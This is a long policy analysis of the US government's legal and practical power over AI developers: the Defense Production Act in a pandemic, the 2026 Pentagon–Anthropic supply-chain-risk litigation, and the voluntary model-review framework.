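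Robertson and Wu set two conditions for copying Warp Speed. Most of those involved must agree on an urgent, specific goal, and the basic science must already exist. AI meets the science condition fairly well, but there is no such agreement on a goal. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies asked Washington to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research together with other countries, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They warned that the companies were close to fully automating that research and that this would be dangerous. Laye wants the government to speed up the research that these employees want it to be able to slow down.

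The analogy also depends on three features of the vaccine market:

- **A defined product.** Officials knew which virus they were fighting and could state how safe and effective a vaccine had to be, so they could write a purchase contract before it existed. D'Souza and Snyder doubt that anyone could have done this for the first atomic bomb or the Moon landing. A general-purpose AI model is closer to those projects. Laye's tenfold speed-up is a definite number, but the parties to a contract could argue endlessly about whether a model had achieved it.
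- **A regulator with a pass mark.** AI has no counterpart to the FDA. No federal agency licenses frontier models against a published standard before release, and researchers do not yet know enough to set a reliable one. The Federation of American Scientists has called for federal research on AI reliability, noting that models behave in ways that researchers struggle to predict or control. An AI version of Warp Speed would therefore have no equivalent of the two-month rule to defend.
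- **A buyer of last resort.** The government promised to buy vaccines that might otherwise have had no certain market. It could make a similar promise for a specialised AI tool. But the leading AI developers already sell their models to businesses and the public, so for them a federal purchase would be one more sale.

AI developers do not need the government as a buyer, and this matters most for state control. The government got inspectors and licensing rights from vaccine companies that took its development money. It got neither from Pfizer, which took none. Today's largest AI developers are more like Pfizer. Officials would have to offer them something that customers and investors cannot, such as protection from foreign spies or priority for scarce equipment. Legal immunity might also appeal to them, but the PREP Act covers medical products, and a general-purpose model would not obviously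 qualify.

Backing several projects at once would also be more dangerous with AI than it was with vaccines. A vaccine that failed its trials never reached the public, so backing six at once cost money but added little danger. An AI project can fail by producing a very capable system that its makers cannot control, and backing six projects would create six chances for that to happen.

Operation Warp Speed's approach fits much better if the government wants a medical product that AI helped create. Such a drug or vaccine still has a defined purpose, the FDA still reviews it, and HHS can still promise to buy it. In a pandemic, officials could order it on much the same terms as in 2020 and let the manufacturer choose its AI tools.

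## Which legal powers would a pandemic open over AI companies in the United States?

A pandemic would give the US government few new legal powers over AI companies, because it can already use most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) without declaring an emergency. The DPA clearly lets officials put their orders for an existing AI model ahead of other customers' orders, but it probably does not let them make a company build a different model. These powers expire unless Congress renews them, and as of early December 2026 they were due to expire on December 11.

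### Why a disease counts as national defense

The DPA exists to promote "national defense", which the statute defines to include homeland security, critical infrastructure protection, and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, as well as military needs. The Stafford Act covers natural, accidental, and man-made disasters, so a president could use the DPA in either a natural or an engineered pandemic.

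An order must still serve the pandemic response. Courts would probably accept any plausible link, because the statute largely lets the president decide what national defense requires. Reserving chips for vaccine design would easily meet this requirement. Taking them to train a general-purpose model for the government would be harder to justify by the pandemic alone, although the president might cite military needs instead.

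### What the president can order

The central provision of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), authorizes the government's rated orders. The president may require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept such an order. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

Computing power fits this wording well. The statute defines facilities to include buildings and the services that go with using them, which describes a data centre that rents out its chips. Access to a model over the internet also fits, because it is a service. Model weights fit less well, because a developer that sells access to its model usually keeps the weights to itself.

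Under the next clause, 4511(b), the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after making the findings about scarcity and need that Trump made for medical supplies in March 2020. The government can therefore buy computing time for its own researchers without any findings, but it would need them to ration AI chips across the economy. It is unclear whether the government would also need them to ration rented computing time, because 4511(b) mentions only materials.

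The required findings are fairly easy for a president to make. President Trump declared in a single sentence that elemental phosphorus and the weedkiller glyphosate both met the test, in the White House's 2026 order *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*. AI developers already compete for chips, so a president could call chips scarce without much argument.

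### When a company may refuse

The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13, require companies to accept most of them and forbid charging the government more than comparable customers. A company that cannot deliver by the requested date must turn the order down and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also refuse in a few other cases, three of which matter for AI:

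- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment. A developer could cite this if officials rejected its usage terms.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service. This is the natural objection to an order for a retrained model.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This could protect a model that a developer has never released, or a data centre that it does not rent out.

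The Commerce Department can override these protections, and an emergency leaves little time to use them. A company normally has ten or fifteen working days to answer a rated order, but once a disaster has struck, officials can demand an answer within six hours.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so its executives would worry more about prison. The law would protect a company that complied from damages claims by customers it kept waiting by doing so.

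### Which department could order computing power?

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the president's Title I powers among departments. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the order as the government's operating manual for the DPA. HHS holds the Title I powers over "health resources", meaning the drugs, devices, facilities and services needed to treat people or keep them healthy. The Commerce Department holds them over whatever the order does not assign to another department.

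HHS could argue that computing becomes a health resource when scientists use it to search for a drug, but a data centre that mostly serves office software and chatbots is less clearly a health resource than a ventilator is. Commerce would be the safer choice. It could arrange the rating for HHS once the homeland security secretary had determined in writing that the programme was necessary or appropriate for national defense.

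A president can bypass this division of labour with a new order. Trump did so for medical supplies in March 2020, and the phosphorus order also sets aside Executive Order 13603 (2012). Trump has also amended the 2012 order twice in 2026. The second amendment, in September, let the Interior and Energy departments each use the DPA for the forms of energy they oversee, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). That could affect a data centre's power supply.

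### Money and information

Under Title III, the government could pay for chips for a public health agency or for a specialised biological model. A declared emergency changes Title III more than any other part of the DPA. Purchases and subsidies under Title III normally need an act of Congress once they pass $50 million for a given shortfall (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The president can waive that requirement during a national emergency.

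Title III funding is small by the AI industry's standards. Its fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next, while a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries nationwide. To buy computing power at scale, the government would need more money from Congress, which provided $10 billion for DPA work on COVID-19 in 2021.

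Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. President Biden used it in 2023 for Executive Order 14110, which required developers of very large models to report their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the test results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

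In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI companies under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Trump rescinded the order before the department finished the rule. The statute remained, so a president could revive the reporting during an outbreak without asking Congress. Title VII is a better basis for asking what models and data centres can do than for demanding users' private chats, which investigators would normally need a warrant to obtain.

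### First place in the queue for a model

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over its limits on military uses of its model, Claude. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that what the law allows depends on exactly what the government demands.

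He considers priority access well established. Officials already use ratings for software and IT services, and the government would be buying the same product as everyone else. In a pandemic, a priority order could guarantee vaccine researchers access to a model even when demand was high, and the company could hardly object that it did not sell the service. But the researchers would get only what other customers get, with the same safeguards, which might block some of their questions about pathogens.

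### A share of a data centre

If a cloud company already rents out chips, a rated order for some of them is almost as legally secure as an order for a model. The company would have to put the order ahead of other customers' orders, possibly including those of the AI developers that rent nearly all their computing power.

The government would probably need its allocation power to reserve capacity before it knew who would use it, or to obtain capacity in a data centre that its owner does not rent out. Commerce's rules allow a "set-aside", an order to hold back capacity for future rated orders. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.

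There are few modern precedents. One is the 2020 order that kept protective equipment in the country, but it restricted where companies could sell goods and did not take over the companies' own equipment. A court would probably accept an order that reserved a modest share of a company's chips for vaccine research. If the order took most of the chips for many months, the company could argue that the disease did not require it.

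### A model without its usage terms

AI developers set conditions on how their models can be used. They might forbid certain military uses, for example, or work on dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, officials might want the conditions on biology removed.

The government's best argument is that the product stays the same, because the model would keep its weights and abilities and only the contract would change. The rules let a company refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but Commerce can override the refusal. Officials could instead use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

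The company would reply that its restrictions are part of the service. If it sells the model to no one without them, the government is asking for a new product, which the statute does not clearly require a company to make. The company could add that Congress meant the statute's language on conditions to apply to rationing, where it binds the people who receive scarce goods, and not to let the government rewrite the supplier's contract.

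Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher he cites, thinks neither side's case is "a slam dunk".

Whether the government can order a company to lift its restrictions could depend on how the company enforces them and what it already sells. Some restrictions exist only in the contract, while others work through filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Switching off a filter changes what the customer receives, so it looks more like creating a new product than deleting a clause does. But if the company already offers approved laboratories a version with looser biological filters, its defence against an order is weaker, because officials can say that they want something it sells.

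### A retrained model

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and signing a new contract or removing a filter would not undo that training. An order to retrain the model would have the weakest legal basis of the four demands, because the retrained model looks much more like a new product.

Federal agencies, including FEMA, say they can make companies accept orders for things those companies do not normally make. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees. He argues that if Congress had wanted to grant such a power, it should have stated it clearly in the law. General Motors might have tested this in 2020, since it did not normally make ventilators, but it had already volunteered to make them.

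The government could argue that the DPA covers retraining, because the act's definition of services includes work needed to develop a "critical technology item". Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this. He compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, than it had under the procedural law it used against Apple, but judges might still be unwilling to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

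The government's power would also be limited in practice because, as with the meat plants, it could give the company an order but could not make its staff do the work. Few people outside a developer know how to retrain its model without damaging it.

Officials could try to get around this by demanding the model's weights and doing the work themselves. A developer that has never supplied its weights to a customer could again answer that they are not for sale. If the developer has published the weights, officials can download them without an order.

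### The DPA Modernization Act

A bill in Congress would mention pandemics in Title I for the first time. The House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would rewrite much of the law:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Title I orders | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense |
| Control of general civilian distribution | Findings of scarcity and need | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
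| Time limit on that control | None | One year, with an extension of up to 180 days |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Government shares bought under the DPA's purchasing section | No set cap | Below 15% of the company |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service takes the bill to mean that a president could use Title I only in one of the three kinds of emergency. But the bill puts that requirement in 4511(b), the clause on general civilian distribution, and leaves ordinary priority orders outside it. This narrower reading also makes more sense in practice, because Congress is unlikely to have meant to require an emergency for each of the Defense Department's routine rated orders.

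During a declared pandemic, the two readings would have much the same effect, because the health secretary would already have determined that a public health emergency existed. Only the narrower reading would also let officials give vaccine researchers priority access to a model while the outbreak was still small and no emergency had been declared, or after the emergency had ended.

The bill's triggers would not restrain a determined president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself. But he would have to use the power to address that emergency, which would make it harder to ration chips in the name of a disease and then give them to an unrelated AI project. The time limit would restrain him more. The COVID-19 public health emergency lasted more than three years, but under this bill any control over the civilian market would have had to end after about 18 months.

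The rules on shares would block most government purchases of leading AI developers. Besides the 15% cap, the government could invest under this section only if the company could not raise more equity privately on reasonable terms, and the largest developers have had no trouble finding investors. The government would also have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. These rules would not cover shares that the government obtained under another law or by agreement.

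The bill would also let officials waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If that term covered AI models, officials might use this power to remove AI companies' grounds for refusing a rated order.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since.

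### A law that keeps expiring

Congress has instead extended the existing DPA for short periods. The law lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September. The next extension moved that date to 11 December and changed nothing else in the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). This extension was part of a stopgap funding law that took effect on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). In early December, negotiators had still not agreed on the next funding bill, according to Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*.

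Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, so the law is unlikely to end permanently. But if an outbreak began during a lapse, the president could not issue new rated orders under the law until Congress acted.

A few provisions never expire, including one that lets competing companies make joint emergency plans with the government's approval and some protection from antitrust law. AI and cloud companies could use it to voluntarily pool computing power for vaccine research.

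### What other emergency laws add

When the health secretary declares a public health emergency, HHS can make grants, sign contracts and investigate the disease more freely, but it cannot use the declaration to give orders to a technology company. The declaration lasts 90 days and is renewable. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act allows rules to stop diseases from spreading, but the measures it lists, such as inspection, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals or goods, are unlike an order to a data centre.

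The National Emergencies Act gives the president no power over companies by itself, but a declaration under it activates powers in other statutes, including the Title III waiver. The president has to name the powers he is using and renew the emergency each year. Of these other statutes, the Communications Act comes closest to allowing the president to commandeer facilities. It lets him take control of facilities for wire communication, with compensation, but only in a war or under the threat of one. A natural pandemic would not meet that condition, and it is doubtful that the law covers AI data centres.

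The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if a threat comes largely from abroad. Presidents invoke it readily. Trump cited it in August 2026 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*. If a foreign group released an engineered virus, the president could use the act to cut foreign customers off from American models or cloud services, but it would not help him make an American company work for American hospitals.

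### The steel mills and other limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

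A priority order for a model would fall in the strong category, because the DPA authorises it. Seizing an AI company would probably fall in the weak category, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse and a pandemic would not restore it.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect a statute to be clear before the executive branch uses it to claim a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning against two pandemic measures. In 2021 it blocked a national ban on evictions that health officials had based on section 361, and in 2022 it blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. Rozenshtein counts the Court's 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs as another example. He adds that the DPA is less vulnerable than those laws because Congress plainly meant it to be used to direct industry.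 The doctrine would pose little threat to a priority order, but courts could use it to block an order to retrain a model.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. Two cases from the Second World War show what might count as taking. The government had to cover a coal company's losses after seizing and running its mine, but it owed nothing to gold mine owners it had ordered to shut down so that their workers could do more useful jobs. Using an AI company's data centre would resemble the first case, and ordering the company to withdraw a model would resemble the second.

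The Supreme Court has also held that trade secrets can count as property. If officials took a developer's weights, they might owe compensation even though the developer kept its own copy, and the amount could be enormous. For rented chips, a court could base compensation on the market rate. The government can still take property if it pays, but the compensation owed limits how much it can afford to take.

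Free speech is the least settled limit. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, forced retraining would make a company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that the Constitution protects some of websites' choices about what to show users, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A company could make a stronger speech argument about a model's political or moral judgements than about its technical answers to vaccine researchers.

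### What would happen if a company resisted

Bullock expects a company to obey under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days. In a pandemic, the timing of the lawsuit might matter as much as the law. In May 2020 the Supreme Court let California's limits on church services stand, and Chief Justice John Roberts stressed deference to officials facing a fast-moving disease. That November, with a new justice, the Court blocked similar limits in New York. An AI company that sued in the first weeks of an outbreak would probably find judges more cautious about blocking the government than one that sued six months later.

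The government may never need to win such a case. Baker notes that a possible legal power is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through negotiation. A company that refused to help during a deadly outbreak would also face public anger, however the courts ruled on its usage terms.

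## How far does the US government already control AI developers without a pandemic?

In 2026, without a pandemic, the US government shut a leading AI developer out of military supply chains, made the same company withdraw two models, and delayed a rival's launch. It apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. The measures it did take are the baseline for judging what a pandemic would add.

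### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

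In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a limit to "lawful" uses would be weak. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

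The Pentagon did not want a supplier to restrict the military beyond what the law requires. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also doubted that the Pentagon could count on Claude during an operation. He said Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic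 would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits, though whether the law allows this is disputed. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

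Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the administration had by then apparently given up on the DPA.

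The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. This was the first time it had applied the designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

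Government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

If Hegseth had used the DPA to remove Claude's limits, he would have reached the fourth rung of the ladder of control, where the government dictates what a company builds, releases or withholds. The designation is harder to place on the ladder, because it left Anthropic free to build and sell Claude as it liked. But it punished the company for keeping control of its terms, and showed other suppliers that they could be punished for doing the same.

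### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Main danger it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
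| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, because Anthropic got a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, finished after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close". The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and instead argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon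 to choose another supplier.

The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, thought the judge had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

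The D.C. Circuit majority was closer to this view. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law covers a supplier's actions, not its motives. Anthropic could not change a model it had already delivered, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That argument could apply to any developer, since nobody can fully predict what a frontier model will do.

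Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the laws define risk differently and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin's account is more convincing for the government-wide ban, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The majority's account is more plausible for the narrower decision to stop buying from a company that had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

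On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "and others" nearly unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but the broader bans have no force.

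### Early access by invitation

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other officials wanted its newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks.

Mythos also alarmed the White House, which had spent its first year removing constraints on AI. By May it was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Sources at leading AI companies said the companies were cooperating, and Axios reported that they saw a partnership as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

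On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to select those partners.

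The order also states that the section does not authorize mandatory licences or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. It notes that officials could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short.

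On paper, this order belongs on the lowest rung, demands for information, and is milder than the other examples there because a company may refuse. It sets up a test of hacking skills but does not mention biology, a gap that matters for a pandemic. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, had a special threshold for models trained on biological data.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive used export controls, so it was binding and belongs on the fourth rung.

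On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The request had delayed the open launch by nearly two weeks, with much the same effect as a fourth-rung order.

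The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it to the leading companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from sources and press reports:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
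- Companies submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.
- During the review, the developer's own employees have limited access to the model.
- It appears to leave out models whose weights the developer publishes.

If the report about employees is accurate, the framework covers more than information, because it also affects how a company uses its own unreleased model. It is odd that the framework omits published weights, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

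The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The government sets the standard, decides who gets early access, and in practice approves the release. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order. The Center worries that a president could secretly favour one political party or punish a company he dislikes. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October.

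The administration's reply is in the executive order, which promises to work "collaboratively" with industry, rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and disclaims licensing. This is a fair account of what the order does. But the disclaimer limits only how officials may read one section of the order. It does not limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls, which gave the voluntary review its force.

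The evidence that the government already licenses AI models is still limited. It is mainly one binding order and one request that a company obeyed, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A licensing system would also punish developers for releasing models without approval, and there is no known case of a developer skipping the review and being punished for it. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate, as the critics say, but it is unclear how the government would treat one that openly declined.

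### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. The accord contained promises but no dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change AI's legal definition, so it added little control over developers.

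*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is a vice chair. That month Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. His warning supports the critics' view of the voluntary framework because it openly links cooperation to the tool Commerce used in June.

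*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, with no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

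The accord ranks at or just below the lowest level of government control, because the companies have promised to supervise themselves more closely and still decide what to build and when to release it.

### What would a pandemic add?

| Measure in 2026 | Force | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the DPA on Anthropic, February | Threat, apparently dropped | Fourth rung, if carried out |
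| Supply-chain-risk designation, March | Binding, partly overturned | Beside the ladder: a penalty for refusing terms |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Voluntary | First rung |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding, temporary | Fourth rung |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June | Request, which OpenAI obeyed | Fourth rung in effect |
| Unpublished framework, August | Voluntary | First rung, with some elements of the fourth |
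| Accord and deadlines, September and December | Voluntary | First rung or just below |
| Michael's warning, October | Threat | Fourth rung, if carried out |

Contracts, early access and threats gave the government a good deal of influence over AI developers without a public health emergency. This suggests that a pandemic would speed up state control more than create it. It might not speed up control over model releases by much, because the government issued a binding order about Mythos 66 days after Anthropic announced it, and now has a review process, a task force and a precedent.

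It is less clear that the threats changed what the companies did. Anthropic faced the harshest threats and still refused. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, but it may have wanted the contract anyway, and Hegseth had said that other vendors never shared Anthropic's concerns. The delayed launch of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of government influence, because OpenAI plainly did not want the delay.

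The government's control over AI developers in 2026 partly reflects a war and a fear of hacking. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The fear of hacking came from the alarm over Mythos. Control could weaken if the war and the fear subside, or if the full court rules for Anthropic, and a pandemic that began after that would make more difference.

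Some of these tools would also work badly in a pandemic. The Pentagon could threaten to stop buying Claude because it had other suppliers, but a health agency that relied on one company's model during an outbreak could not make that threat as easily. After Trump's February directive, the Department of Health and Human Services moved to disable its access to Claude. In a pandemic, that might have hurt the response more than it hurt the company.

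Health agencies may not need to threaten AI developers to get their cooperation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

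The claim that a pandemic would mainly speed things up is weakest for computing power. None of the 2026 measures gave the government priority over a company's other customers or required a cloud provider to allocate its chips to particular users. Those powers are the second and third rungs, where the government's response to COVID-19 began. If officials needed large amounts of computing power to fight a disease, they would be using a kind of control they have not yet tried on the AI industry.

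## What would a government need from AI companies in a pandemic, and could it take their computing power?

A government fighting a pandemic would mostly need access to existing AI models. It would also need computing power, but far less than companies use to train new models. It could probably buy both. Forcing companies to provide them would help mainly if other customers had already reserved every suitable chip, or if a company refused to give scientists access to a restricted model they needed.

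### What AI could speed up

AI has made its most visible progress in design. In June 2026, Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* reported the first human test of a vaccine designed entirely by AI, from researchers at the University of Cambridge. Anthropic has used its models to design proteins, which include antibodies. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* presents this as a way to shorten the early stages of drug development, but says much of the rest depends more on policy and operations than on better science.

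Health agencies could also use AI for planning. In May 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to selected US and allied government partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early warning, outbreak planning and diagnostics among the intended uses. During COVID-19, researchers in San Diego forecast how many hospital beds each California county would need, and others worked on medical supply chains. AI models that write software could now build such forecasts with fewer specialists, but the forecasts would still depend on how quickly hospitals reported their cases.

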